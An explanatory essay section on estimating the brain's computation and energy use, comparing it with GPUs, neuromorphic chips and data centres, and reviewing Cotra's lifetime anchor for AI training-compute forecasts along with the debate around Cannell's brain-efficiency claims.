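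Cannell first argues that a reliable bit operation takes more energy than Landauer's minimum, which is about 0.02 electronvolts at room temperature (one electronvolt, or eV, is 1.6e-19 joules). According to him, a switch that uses only the minimum gives the wrong answer about half the time, because random heat disturbs it. Cutting the error rate to 1% takes about 0.1 eV, and highly reliable switching takes about 1 eV, some 50 times the minimum.

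Cannell estimates the energy a synapse needs by treating each synaptic event as a multiplication of the incoming signal by the synapse's weight. The synapse is analog, so the number of charged particles that move represents the result, and random variation in that number limits the result's precision. By his estimate, multiplying with 8 bits of precision (256 distinct levels) takes about 100,000 charged particles. At 0.1 eV each, that is roughly 10,000 eV per event, and he puts the total for 1e14 to 1e15 events a second at 0.1 to 1 watt. He notes in support that about as many ions cross the receiving cell's membrane during a typical synaptic event.

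The choice of 8 bits matters a lot because, by Cannell's rule, each extra bit of precision takes about four times as many carriers. A 5-bit synapse would need about a sixtieth as many as an 8-bit one. He cites measurements that average about 5 bits in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory. He defends using 8 bits by arguing that artificial networks need 5 to 8 bits per parameter to learn well, and that the most precise synapses account for most of the energy.

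The last part of the argument concerns wiring, which takes up most of the volume of both brains and chips. Cannell models a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, and assumes that each tile uses about 1 eV to pass along one bit. This gives about 100 femtojoules (1e-13 joules) to move one bit one millimetre, which is close to what wires on real chips use. The brain has nearly a million kilometres of nerve fibre. If each stretch carries 10 bits a second, the wiring needs about 1 watt.

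Cannell assumes that the brain uses about 10 watts, half the usual figure. The synapses and wiring together would need at least 1 or 2 watts, so on his account there isn't much left to save. He also thinks the brain's layout is hard to beat, because it stores each weight at the synapse that uses it. A graphics chip has to fetch its weights from memory about 3 centimetres away. For a network the size of a brain, he estimates that reading every weight once would take 3,000 joules, so a hundred reads a second would draw 300 kilowatts.

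### Laws of physics and limits of engineering

The main reply is DaemonicSigil's *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023). It accepts much of Cannell's picture of how brains and chips work, but argues that thermodynamics doesn't require them to work that way.

DaemonicSigil first disputes the factor of 50 for reliability. A reliable bit may need a lot of energy to hold it in place, but a well-designed device can recover most of it when erasing the bit, and only $kT\ln 2$ has to turn into heat. In a later post, DaemonicSigil worked through the physics in detail and again concluded that energy close to $kT$ is enough for reliable erasure.

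The second objection is that a computer doesn't have to multiply with analog parts. The minimum energy needed to multiply two 8-bit numbers digitally is less than 0.32 eV (16 bits at 0.02 eV each). DaemonicSigil puts Cannell's analog figure at about 6,000 eV, nearly 20,000 times as much. Moving a bit has no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. Light and superconductors come closer to this ideal than ordinary wires do.

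Cannell replied in the comments that he was discussing only conventional computers, which turn all the energy of each bit into heat, as the brain does. People don't know how to build any other kind at scale. Another commenter objected that his usual wording made a much stronger claim, and Cannell agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation".

That concession matters for forecasting because a thermodynamic limit would apply to every future chip, while a limit on conventional designs applies only until someone builds a different kind. That may still take a long time. Frank thought the move to reversible computing could take decades even after researchers solve the basic problems. Experts also disagree about whether reversible computing would help. Wolpert believes that a reversible computer loses its energy savings when it clears its memory for the next job. Riedel is sceptical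 of this kind of objection, because most interesting computations use far more memory for intermediate steps than for their inputs and outputs.

In April 2023 a reader who admired Cannell's analysis but couldn't check it offered money to people who could, in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*. One commenter thought that the conclusion that the brain is close to maximally efficient failed a basic sanity check. To pass on a single impulse, a synapse releases around 10,000 molecules and the cell lets in thousands of ions, and then it has to pump them all back. Cannell answered that a synapse also stores a weight, multiplies by it and updates it, and that a digital circuit would need roughly 10,000 to 100,000 transistors to do the same work.

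Another commenter said that Cannell had confused the computation needed to model a synapse with the computation that a synapse does. Simulating the particles in a container of gas might take 1e15 FLOP/s, but the particles aren't performing 1e15 FLOP/s, and nobody could use the gas to do that much arithmetic. A chip rated at 1e15 FLOP/s can multiply whatever numbers its user supplies. So even if every synapse does its job with perfect efficiency, the brain may not be an efficient way to produce thought, because thought might not need all of those synaptic operations.

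Cannell replied that people count a graphics chip's FLOP/s in the same way, even when a badly written program wastes most of them. He treated how well a brain or a chip uses its operations as a separate question about software. He also thought the success of artificial neural networks was good evidence that synapses do similar work.

The reply is fair about hardware, but it does not refute the commenter's main point. Premise 2 of the timelines argument is about the computation needed for human-level performance, while Cannell's energy figures are for the computation that synapses perform. If a better program needs only a hundredth of the brain's operations, a chip can use a hundred times as much energy per operation as the brain does without drawing more power.

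The wiring model did worse. A commenter called spxtr tested it against a real cable, 100 metres of rigid coax. If 1 watt of signal goes in at 5 gigahertz, about 0.09 watts come out the far end and the rest turns into heat. Standard formulas for electrical noise imply that the cable can carry about 160 billion bits a second under those conditions. The loss is therefore about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, about 1/200 of the 10 femtojoules that Cannell had given as a lower bound. Byrnes, whose hardware estimates came up in the previous section, objected to the model's use of tiles. On a short wire in a chip, the voltage rises along the whole length almost at once, so the wire doesn't use energy copying each bit from one tile to the next.

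The coaxial cable example shows that no law of nature requires wires to use this much energy, though it doesn't show that the brain's wires could use less, since coaxial cable is no use inside a chip or a skull. As spxtr put it, real chips use 10 to 100 femtojoules because of a range of engineering constraints.

The organiser announced the results in July 2023, in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*. Byrnes, DaemonicSigil, spxtr and Ege Erdil, who had first suggested the cable test, won $150 each, and Cannell put up part of the money. The prizes were for new technical arguments, whether or not they were right, so they don't settle the dispute. But the organiser, a self-described layman who had earlier given a talk on Cannell's ideas, had become much more sceptical of them and judged that the tile model "seems likely invalid". He still thought Cannell's account of the trade-offs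 between speed, memory and energy was sensible.

### Paying for the extra power

If Cannell is right that the brain is about as efficient as any practical computer can be, silicon would use more energy for the same work, perhaps forever. Byrnes didn't think this mattered much. A machine that drew 1,000 times the brain's power would use 20 kilowatts, and the electricity would still cost less per hour than his local minimum wage.

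He had worked through a more pessimistic case in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021). If it takes 1e15 FLOP/s to match a brain and the hardware performs 5e9 FLOP per joule, the machine needs

$$\frac{10^{15}\ \text{FLOP/s}}{5\times10^{9}\ \text{FLOP/J}} = 200{,}000\ \text{watts}$$

That is 10,000 times what the brain uses, and Byrnes put the electricity bill at $20 an hour.

He offered 5e9 as a guess, and AI chips do far better on the simple arithmetic that neural networks use. By Cannell's figures, a graphics chip from 2021 roughly matched the brain's rate of operations on about 300 watts, which works out at about 3e12 low-precision operations per joule. Part of the difference is probably precision, since the cost of a multiplication rises faster than the number of bits in it. The same division gives very different results for the rival estimates of the brain's computation:

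| FLOP/s needed | Power at 5e9 FLOP per joule (Byrnes) | Power at 3e12 operations per joule (Cannell's 2021 chip) |
|---|---|---|
| 1e15 | 200 kilowatts | 300 watts |
| 1e17 | 20 megawatts | 30 kilowatts |
| 1e20 | 20 gigawatts | 30 megawatts |

A newer chip that managed 1e13 operations per joule would bring the top row down to 100 watts, five times what the brain uses. These figures cover only the arithmetic, and moving data takes more energy. For a single brain-sized network that has to read all its weights a hundred times a second, Cannell's figure for memory is 300 kilowatts, a thousand times the 300 watts for arithmetic. Programmers reduce the memory energy per copy by running many copies of the network at once, so that each read serves all of them.

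For comparison, a commenter on the award announcement noted that a very powerful desktop computer uses about 1 kilowatt and a single data centre rack about 10. If 1e15 FLOP/s is enough, energy use doesn't prevent silicon from matching a brain. At 1e20 FLOP/s, energy becomes a serious expense. Even the 30 megawatts in the right-hand column would cost $3,000 an hour at the price Byrnes assumed, so Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's doubts about cheap AI workers follow from their estimate of the brain's computing power.

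Estimates based on the efficiency of real chips already account for human technology usually being less efficient than biology, so adding a further penalty would be a mistake. In Byrnes's example, the 200-kilowatt machine is 10,000 times less efficient than a brain. Multiplying its power by another 1,000, on the grounds that artefacts are generally that much worse than their natural counterparts, would give 200 megawatts and count the same inefficiency twice.

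Energy estimates are much larger for copying the brain's biology. Chiel and colleagues cite an earlier calculation that mimicking a human brain would take orders of magnitude more energy than the United States produces in a year. It used energy figures from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain with biologically realistic circuits. The calculation is a reason to doubt that anyone will soon simulate a whole human brain in that much detail, but it doesn't estimate the energy needed for human-level performance.

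Energy could still limit how many such machines exist. In reply to Byrnes, Cannell said that the world produces less than 5 terawatts of power, enough for at most 250 million human-level AIs at 20 kilowatts each. He agreed that the supply of chips was by far the tighter limit at the time. A ceiling of 250 million would not delay the first human-level AI.

Running a brain-like computer faster raises the power it needs, but doesn't have to raise the total energy it uses. Cannell estimates that an efficient one would use 10 watts at the brain's own speed, 10 kilowatts at a thousand times that speed and 10 megawatts at a million times. He warned that without cooling the fastest version would get hotter than the surface of the sun, and critics in the prize thread replied that anyone who built one would cool it. At a thousand times the brain's speed, 30 years of subjective time would pass in about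 11 days, so the machine would use the same total energy as the 10-watt version running for 30 years.

Over those 30 years, or about 1e9 seconds, a real brain uses 2e10 joules, which is 5.6 megawatt-hours. At 1e15 FLOP/s, it would perform 1e24 FLOP in that time. Cannell's 2021 chip would need about 83 megawatt-hours for the same number of operations, 15 times as much as the brain. At Byrnes's 5e9 FLOP per joule, the same operations would take 56,000 megawatt-hours. His electricity bill implies a price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, so the electricity would cost about $8,000 for Cannell's chip and about $5.6 million at Byrnes's efficiency.

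A training run of 1e26 FLOP on chips like Cannell's would take at least 8,300 megawatt-hours, about as much as 1,500 brains use in 30 years. Real runs use more, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and the cooling needs power too. But the model has to be trained only once, however many copies of it developers run. With 1,500 copies in use, the training energy per copy would be about what one human brain uses in 30 years.

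## Measuring current hardware against the brain

A single AI chip on sale in 2026 performs more arithmetic per second than Carlsmith thinks the brain's tasks probably require. But storing one byte for each of the brain's synapses would take about 350 of those chips. A machine that matches the brain needs enough arithmetic, memory and communication speed between chips, so its size depends on whichever requirement takes the most chips.

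### Arithmetic

The chip is the Rubin GPU. GPUs, or graphics processing units, began as chips for drawing images, and AI companies now use them to train and run large models. NVIDIA, which designed the Rubin, gives these specifications:

| One Rubin GPU | Maximum |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic on 4-bit numbers | 3.5e16 FLOP/s |
| Arithmetic on 8-bit numbers | 1.75e16 FLOP/s |
| Arithmetic on 16-bit numbers | 4e15 FLOP/s |
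| Arithmetic on 64-bit numbers | 3.3e13 FLOP/s |
| Memory | 288 gigabytes |
| Memory bandwidth | 19.2 terabytes a second |
| Link to other GPUs in the same rack | 3 terabytes a second |
| Link to the wider network, both directions together | 0.45 terabytes a second |

The chip works faster on numbers with fewer bits. Cannell argued that artificial networks need 5 to 8 bits per parameter to learn well, so the 8-bit rate is a sensible choice for a brain-like network. A detailed simulation of the voltages inside cells may need 64-bit numbers, on which the chip is about 530 times slower than on 8-bit numbers.

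Real programs don't reach these maximum rates, because the arithmetic units spend part of their time waiting for data. When Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated the cost of brain-like computing in 2023, they assumed about 1e15 useful FLOP/s from the H100, then NVIDIA's newest AI chip, which has a maximum of 4e15. That maximum counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips. Without them it is 2e15, so they assumed that a program could use about half of the ordinary maximum. A slightly more cautious 40% gives the Rubin 7e15 useful FLOP/s on 8-bit numbers.

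At that rate, 1e15 FLOP/s takes a seventh of one GPU and 1e17 takes 14 GPUs. The top of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's range, 1e21, takes about 140,000. The true utilization could be half or twice the assumed 40%, but that error is small because estimates of the brain's computation differ by a factor of a million.

### Memory

Storing one byte for each of 1e14 synapses takes 100 terabytes, which fills the memory of 347 Rubin GPUs. With 1e15 synapses, it takes a petabyte (1,000 terabytes), or about 3,500 GPUs.

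The 347 GPUs could perform about 2.4e18 useful FLOP/s, over 2,000 times Carlsmith's central estimate. So if the brain needs less than about 2e18 FLOP/s, the number of chips depends on memory, and most of their arithmetic units sit idle. Arithmetic becomes the tighter limit only for estimates as high as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's.

Limited memory bandwidth can further raise the number of GPUs needed. A Rubin GPU can read its entire memory about 67 times a second. That is more than enough for a program that looks up a synapse only when an impulse arrives, since the average synapse receives at most about one impulse a second. But the chip engineer who disputed Byrnes's estimate assumed that a program would update every synapse 1,000 times a second. Reading 100 terabytes that often takes 5,200 GPUs.

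GPUs are poorly balanced for this kind of work because they compute much faster than they can fetch data from memory. The Rubin can perform about 900 operations on 8-bit numbers in the time it takes to fetch one byte from memory. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* quotes Cannell's figure of about 1,000 for the GPUs of 2022, so newer chips have hardly changed the ratio. Cannell puts the brain's ratio near 1, because a synapse both stores its weight and uses it.

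Fewer chips would be enough if the program also used the slower memory attached to the ordinary processors in each Rubin rack. A rack has 72 GPUs and up to 54 terabytes of this slower memory, so two racks, with 144 GPUs, could hold all 100 terabytes. Reading everything once would take most of a second, which is too slow for updating every synapse on a fast clock but might suit a program that updates only the synapses that impulses reach.

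Running many identical copies saves much more, because they can share one stored set of weights. Each copy still needs its own record of its neurons' activity. At one byte for each of 1e11 neurons, that is 100 gigabytes, or about a third of a GPU's memory. But a brain-like learner keeps changing its synapses, so once the copies start learning different things, the machine must also store their differences. If every synapse changes, each copy needs its own 100 terabytes.

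The third way out is Byrnes's argument that the brain stores far less information than its number of synapses suggests. He guessed that at least a tenth of the cortex holds the sort of knowledge also found in language models, such as vocabulary, grammar and celebrity gossip. From the size of those models, he estimated that this knowledge would compress to about 1e10 bits. Scaling up to the whole cortex gives 1e11 bits, or roughly 10 gigabytes. As a check, he calculated that a person would accumulate that much by storing 100 bits a second for 25 years, a rate he thought was, if anything, too high.

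This works out at a thousandth of a bit per synapse. Byrnes partly explains why the figure is so low. An image-recognition program can store one edge detector and apply it across the whole picture, but he thinks each small patch of the visual cortex has to learn its own. More generally, a synapse does calculations as well as storing information, so if the brain uses one fact in a thousand calculations, it may need a thousand synapses for it.

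In June 2024 Byrnes raised his upper figure to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. The text of those books alone might come to 3 gigabytes, and Peek also remembered phone books, which are hard to compress. Byrnes also said he had been careless about the difference between how much information a brain has stored and how much it can store. He now thinks a learner needs much more capacity than it ends up using, perhaps because it keeps track of a huge number of possible ideas about the world, most of which turn out to be wrong.

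The second correction matters more for the timelines argument. A finished mind might fit into 100 gigabytes, which is too much for the typical 16-gigabyte gaming card Byrnes had in mind but fits easily on a Rubin. Training it might take far more memory. Cannell thought memory needs would push training to about 1,000 GPUs, and by Byrnes's account he also objected that compressing the memories would increase the computation needed. Byrnes replied that GPT-3, with its compact storage, seemed to need no more computation per thought than the brain. He still listed a need for 10 to 100 terabytes among the more likely ways he could be wrong.

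### Traffic between chips

Hundreds of chips simulating one brain together must also exchange impulses. AI Impacts measures the brain's communication in traversed edges per second (TEPS), a unit from the supercomputer benchmark Graph500. In the benchmark, a computer starts at one point in a huge random network and follows the links outwards until it has visited every point it can reach. Its score is the number of links it follows per second.

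AI Impacts put the brain at 1.8e13 to 6.4e14 TEPS, counting each synaptic event as one link. The Sequoia supercomputer held the record at the time with 2.3e13 TEPS, near the bottom of that range. At 2015 prices, matching the brain's TEPS would have cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. AI Impacts guessed that the price would fall below $100 an hour within seven to fourteen years, because TEPS per dollar seemed to be growing tenfold every four years.

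In late 2025 NVIDIA set a record of 4.1e14 TEPS with 8,192 H100s, on a network of 35 trillion links. That speed is well into the upper part of the brain's range, but the brain has five to nine times as many links, since AI Impacts puts it at 180 to 320 trillion synapses. If each H100 costs $2.50 an hour, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed for very large orders, the machine costs about $20,000 an hour, and matching the brain's TEPS would cost between $900 and $32,000 an hour. So the price has fallen about fivefold in ten years, while AI Impacts' growth rate would have cut it about 300-fold. A record attempt isn't designed to minimize cost, but the forecast looks much too optimistic for this benchmark.

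However, the benchmark is probably much harder than running a brain. In a random network spread over thousands of chips, almost every link leads to a different chip. AI Impacts noted that the brain may have more local connections, but expected this to make only a small difference. Byrnes, in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, estimated the difference at about a factor of a thousand.

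He imagined dividing the brain among 400 chips, so that each simulates a cube of tissue about 13.5 millimetres across. Most nerve fibres are much shorter than that and never leave their cube. The traffic between chips then comes from two sources:

- Long-distance fibres. The brain has about 160,000 kilometres of fibre with the fatty insulation that speeds up impulses. If a typical one is 5 centimetres long and carries 0.1 to 2 impulses a second, these fibres account for 3e8 to 6e9 messages a second.
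- Short fibres that happen to cross from one cube to the next. Byrnes estimated the total area of the boundaries and the number of fibres that cross it, and got 8e9 to 1.6e11 messages a second.

The traffic falls further because a fibre that crosses a boundary and then branches to reach hundreds of synapses needs only one message. The receiving chip can do the branching.

Byrnes warned that his numbers were shaky. When he estimated the density of fibres from images of a small piece of cortex, he got a figure 17 times higher. Even so, chips would exchange only about one-hundredth of the messages in AI Impacts' total.

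The difference is large enough to determine whether the Rubin's network can carry the traffic. Identifying one of 1e11 neurons takes five bytes. If 347 GPUs had to send every synaptic event to another chip, each would send between 0.26 and 9 terabytes a second, but its network link carries only about 0.2 terabytes a second in each direction. With Byrnes's lower count, each GPU sends less than 3 gigabytes a second, about a hundredth of what the link can carry. With the higher count, it sends at most about 40 gigabytes a second, which is still within the link's capacity. Networks handle tiny messages inefficiently, so the program would have to send them in batches, as NVIDIA's engineers did in their record run.

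If the lower estimates of the brain's computation are right, memory is the main obstacle. Communication becomes an obstacle only if the program assigns neurons to chips without regard to where they are in the brain.

### The price of an hour

NVIDIA's specification doesn't include a rental price, so the table uses an assumed price of $10 an hour for each Rubin GPU. That is about twice the lowest price that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders found for an H100 in May 2023.

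| What the machine must do | Rubin GPUs | Dollars an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Perform 1e15 FLOP/s | 0.14 | 1.40 |
| Perform 1e17 FLOP/s | 14 | 140 |
| Perform 1e20 FLOP/s | 14,000 | 140,000 |
| Perform 1e21 FLOP/s | 140,000 | 1.4 million |
| Store 100 gigabytes, Byrnes's upper figure | 0.35 | 3.50 |
| Store a byte for each of 1e14 synapses | 350 | 3,500 |
| Store a byte for each of 1e15 synapses | 3,500 | 35,000 |
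| Read 1e14 synapses 1,000 times a second | 5,200 | 52,000 |

The most expensive row that applies sets the cost of a brain-equivalent hour. At 1e15 FLOP/s and one byte per synapse, a single brain costs $3,500 an hour, although its arithmetic costs only $1.40. Running a thousand identical copies would lower the cost to about $7 an hour each, half for the copy's share of the weights and half for its own neurons.

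Memory capacity per chip is also growing more slowly than arithmetic speed. The Rubin has 3.6 times the memory of an H100 and nearly nine times its 8-bit arithmetic speed. But a designer can add memory to a machine without adding arithmetic hardware, so a company that wanted to run one brain-sized network could probably build something cheaper than 350 Rubins.

### Where the missing five orders of magnitude come from

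Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concluded that hardware in 2023 was about five orders of magnitude short of running human-level AI at a human wage. Their target was $25 an hour, which also had to cover training the AI and a robot body. Their 1e20 to 1e21 FLOP/s would cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour on H100s rented at $2.50 an hour each, and $3 million to $30 million an hour on the CS-2, Cerebras's dinner-plate-sized chip.

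They expected chips to close less than two of those five orders of magnitude. The H100 offered 2.1 times as many FLOP per dollar as the A100, released three years earlier. If that pace of about 27% a year continued for 15 years, the gain would be 38-fold, and they gave a range of 10 to 100. They doubted that even this gain would be easy. The H100 was about 3.2 times as fast as the A100, but about two thirds of that gain came from higher transistor density and clock speed, which they expected to improve more slowly in future. The price per transistor had also risen slightly. The other three or four orders of magnitude would have to come from AI that needs less computation than their figure for the brain.

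The same H100 price gives a very different answer with a lower brain estimate:

| Brain estimate | Cost on H100s in 2023 | Compared with $25 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1e15 FLOP/s | $2.50 an hour | A tenth of the target |
| 1e17 FLOP/s | $250 an hour | 10 times too expensive |
| 1e20 FLOP/s | $250,000 an hour | 10,000 times too expensive |
| 1e21 FLOP/s | $2.5 million an hour | 100,000 times too expensive |

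Nearly all of the gap in arithmetic therefore comes from their estimate of the brain. With an estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s, the hardware was already cheap enough, and with 1e17 it needed a tenfold improvement, which is the low end of their forecast.

Carlsmith's estimates also make their best hope for cheap AI look less remote. They thought it would have to run on a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of the brain's computation, or 1e16 to 1e18 FLOP/s by their numbers. Much of that range falls within what Carlsmith considers plausible for the brain's own tasks, so on his figures such an AI would use roughly as much computation as a brain.

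Allyn-Feuer and Sanders called it "an astonishing claim" that one H100 might match the brain's computation. The claim is less astonishing when memory is considered, because a single H100 couldn't run a brain-sized network however fast it did arithmetic. It has 80 gigabytes of memory, less than a thousandth of what it would take to store one byte per synapse. Storing the full 100 terabytes would take 1,250 H100s, at about $3,100 an hour. The hardware for a single brain-sized network therefore cost about 125 times the target wage in 2023, even at 1e15 FLOP/s. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's running cost covers only arithmetic, not memory.

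### Brain-like chips and brain-sized simulations

Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain by putting memory next to the circuits that use it and by computing only when an impulse arrives. Intel describes its 2024 Hala Point system as the largest of this kind. It fits 1,152 Loihi 2 chips into a box the size of a microwave oven, can hold 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion synapses, and draws at most 2,600 watts. Sandia National Laboratories' *1.15 billion artificial neurons arrive at Sandia* reports that an earlier Intel system, which the labs received three years before Hala Point, had 50 million neurons.

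Matching the human brain's number of neurons would take about 75 Hala Points. Matching its number of synapses would take about 780 if the brain has 1e14 of them, or 7,800 if it has 1e15. The two counts differ so much because Hala Point has only about 110 synapses per neuron at full capacity, while the brain has over a thousand.

Hala Point's design solves the bandwidth problem. All About Industries reports that it has a total memory bandwidth of 16 petabytes a second, so it could read a byte for each of its synapses over 100,000 times a second. A Rubin GPU with a full memory could do this 67 times a second. According to the same article, Hala Point's designers claim that it can run all 1.15 billion of its neurons 20 times faster than a human brain runs its own, and smaller networks up to 200 times faster. The high bandwidth would help explain these speeds.

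Hala Point's brain-like design helps it run a network quickly but gives it no advantage in storing one. The 780 systems would draw about 2 megawatts. NVIDIA plans for 40,000 Rubin GPUs at a 100-megawatt site, or 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, so the 347 GPUs that could store the same number of synapses would draw less than 0.9 megawatts. Ordinary GPUs are therefore at least as power-efficient for holding a very large network that is mostly inactive.

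Hala Point's designers compare its neuron count to that of an owl's brain or a capuchin monkey's cortex. This is a comparison of size, not ability. An owl can find a mouse in the dark by sound, and a machine doesn't gain that skill by having room for as many neurons. The skill depends on which neurons connect and how strongly, which evolution and practice have shaped in the owl. The designers say Hala Point isn't meant for modelling real brains, and Sandia's lead researcher, Craig Vineyard, said he hoped it would be a start towards a brain-based system that learns from real data.

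Simulations on ordinary computers have the same limitation. Izhikevich's brain simulation, for instance, ran on a computer without enough memory to store its synapses, so it had to rebuild them from a rule at every time step. Synapses rebuilt this way can't retain anything from experience. Such a simulation may closely match the brain's size and rhythms, but it has learned nothing, so running it is no evidence that a computer can do what a person can.

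### Whole data centres

The 10,000 terabytes that Izhikevich needed would now fit inside a single data centre. NVIDIA's 100-megawatt design has about 12 petabytes of fast GPU memory, and its 40,000 GPUs could perform 2.8e20 useful FLOP/s at 40% utilization. How many human brains that amounts to depends on what one counts:

| Requirement for each brain | Brains per 100-megawatt site |
|---|---|
| 1e15 FLOP/s | 280,000 |
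| 1e17 FLOP/s | 2,800 |
| 1e20 FLOP/s | 2.8 |
| 1e21 FLOP/s | 0.28 |
| 100 terabytes of its own | 115 |
| 1 petabyte of its own | 11 |

A Japanese project that NVIDIA is working on with Noetra will have 27,500 Rubin GPUs, about two thirds as many. They would provide enough compute for 190,000 brains if a brain needs 1e15 FLOP/s, or for one fifth of a brain if it needs 1e21. Their memory would be enough for 79 brains at 100 terabytes each.

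A gigawatt of the same equipment would multiply every number in the table by ten, enough to perform the arithmetic of nearly three brains even if each brain runs at 1e21 FLOP/s. Premise 1 of the timelines argument, that the brain out-computes current silicon, would then be false for a site of that size on every estimate in the table. On the highest estimates, it would still be true of any single chip or rack.

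## Estimating the computation in a lifetime of learning

The lifetime anchor is an estimate of the training compute for human-level AI that starts from the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood. The best-known version is in Cotra (2020), an Open Philanthropy report titled *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. Cotra asked how much compute it would take, using only the algorithms of 2020, to train a "transformative" model, one able to raise the world's economic growth from roughly 3% a year to 30%.

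She took 1e15 FLOP/s for the brain, in line with Carlsmith's central estimate, and assumed that an intelligent person needs about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to grow from infancy to peak productivity:

$$10^{15}\ \text{FLOP/s} \times 10^{9}\ \text{s} = 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Thirty-two years of learning may be more than is needed. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, Byrnes remarks that the smartest 15-year-olds program better than most adults. But counting only 15 years roughly halves the total computation, while a different estimate of the brain's FLOP/s can change it by several orders of magnitude.

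In 2020, 1e24 FLOP was a modest amount of computation for AI research. It was about ten times what DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar, its program for the video game StarCraft. According to Byrnes, Cotra put the cost of 1e24 FLOP at about $10 million in 2019. The previous section assumed a Rubin GPU that sustains 7e15 FLOP/s and rents for $10 an hour. That GPU performs about 2.5e18 FLOP per dollar, so a lifetime's computation would cost about $400,000.

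### The thousandfold penalty

Cotra expected machines to need more computation than a brain to learn, so she multiplied the 1e24 FLOP by an inefficiency penalty with a median of 1,000, raising the median estimate to about 1e27 FLOP. On this version of the anchor, developers have an even chance of succeeding with 1,000 lifetimes' worth of computation or less, with a long tail of probability at much larger totals. She called the choice of 1,000 somewhat arbitrary but had several reasons for expecting a large number.

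Neural networks have already been trained on far more experience than a person gets in a lifetime. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, which a person would need about 3,000 years to read, or roughly 100 lifetimes of 32 years. OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota, practised for about 200 lifetimes, and AlphaStar for about 10,000. Evolution may also have given babies some grasp of faces, language and physical objects. A machine would have to learn these things, or its designers would have to find out how to build them in.

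Cotra also expected a transformative model to need about ten times the brain's FLOP/s. Larger networks need more training data, so a tenfold increase in a model's FLOP/s raises its training compute about a hundredfold.

The remaining reason was an analogy with other technologies. Christiano had briefly compared human artifacts with their natural counterparts and found that artifacts typically use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run and take 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture. Cotra thought a brain's FLOP/s resembled the energy an artifact uses while running, and the computation in a lifetime of learning resembled the energy used to manufacture it. The manufacturing range would put the training compute between 1e27 and 1e29 FLOP.

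The comparison of data needs is a weaker guide to FLOP than it seems, because GPT-3 went through 100 lifetimes of text using only about a third of the computation a brain performs in one lifetime. Training it took about 3e23 FLOP, or roughly 6 FLOP for each of its 175 billion parameters on each of the 300 billion tokens. Spread over 100 lifetimes of reading, that is about 3e12 FLOP per second, or 1/300 of Carlsmith's central figure for the brain. A network that performed as many FLOP per second as the brain and needed the same amount of reading would take 1e26 FLOP to train. Reaching 1e27 or more requires Cotra's additional assumption that a larger network needs more data.

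### Why Cotra gave the anchor only 5%

Cotra assigned a probability of about 5% to the lifetime anchor, 10% each to anchors based on the human genome and on evolution, and 65% to three anchors based on existing neural networks. The neural-network anchors multiply the computation a model performs per second by the number of examples it needs and by the length of each example:

$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

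Here $F$ is the model's FLOP per second of subjective time, and Cotra's middle estimate for it was 1e16. $P$ is the number of parameters, about 3e14, and $K P^{\alpha}$ is the number of examples. She set $K$ at about 1,700 and $\alpha$ at about 0.8, so a model with ten times the parameters needs about six times the examples. $H$ is the effective horizon length, roughly the subjective time that must pass before feedback shows how well the model is doing.

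A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, but a model learning how to pick up unfamiliar video games might have to play for an hour before anyone could tell whether it was learning quickly. With $H$ at 3,600 seconds, $F$ at 1e11 and $P$ at 3e9, which is smaller than a mouse's brain, the formula gives about 2e25 FLOP. Cotra was very unsure which horizon a transformative model would need. Her middle estimates were 1e31 FLOP if the typical horizon is about 30 seconds, 3e34 if it is about nine hours, and 1e38 if it is about a year. She found long horizons plausible because evolution selected animals for learning well over whole lifetimes, but she thought developers might shorten them by giving feedback along the way or by splitting long tasks into short steps.

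Cotra's first reason for doubting the lifetime anchor was that it conflicts with these estimates. Even 1e31 FLOP is 10,000 times the lifetime anchor with the penalty included. For the anchor to be right, a transformative model might have to run on only 1e11 or 1e12 FLOP/s and learn from examples a few seconds long, or a brain-sized network would have to learn from far less data than the trend in existing networks suggests. She thought both unlikely.

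Cotra also argued that if so little compute were enough, someone would already have succeeded. Even after the penalty, the lifetime anchor implied a substantial chance that less compute than AlphaStar used would suffice, and a large chance that $30 million to $1 billion would have paid for enough compute. Many companies could have spent that much, but none had trained a transformative model. She therefore ruled out totals below 1e23 FLOP and reduced the probability of those between 1e23 and 1e27, most sharply at the low end. This removed about 30% of the anchor's probability and raised its median to about 1e28 FLOP.

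### Byrnes's defence of the anchor

Byrnes answers both objections, but only by making assumptions that Cotra had set aside. He supposes that human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm fundamentally different from deep neural networks, that people could understand this algorithm, and that nobody has discovered it yet. (He says he doesn't exactly believe all of this.) If so, the amount of data that neural networks need is a poor guide to how much the brain's algorithm needs. The lack of a known algorithm would also explain why no company had trained a transformative model by 2020, however cheap the training.

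The reply is sound, but it makes the anchor much less useful for forecasting. If 1e24 FLOP is enough only with an unknown algorithm, the date of human-level AI depends on when someone finds that algorithm, which hardware trends can't predict. Disappointing training runs also can't count as evidence against the anchor, since they all used other algorithms.

Byrnes also argues that the thousandfold penalty counts inefficiency twice. Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's activity is already expressed in operations on a chip, and forecasters then apply the prices of real chips. Adding a penalty because human artifacts are worse than natural ones repeats the mistake Byrnes illustrates with his energy example.

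Byrnes adds that a silicon copy of the brain's learning algorithm should learn as much as a brain does from the same experience. The machine would then need as many subjective seconds as a person, so its disadvantage over a lifetime would equal its disadvantage in any one second. The same range would therefore apply to running a brain and to manufacturing it, instead of a worse one for manufacturing.

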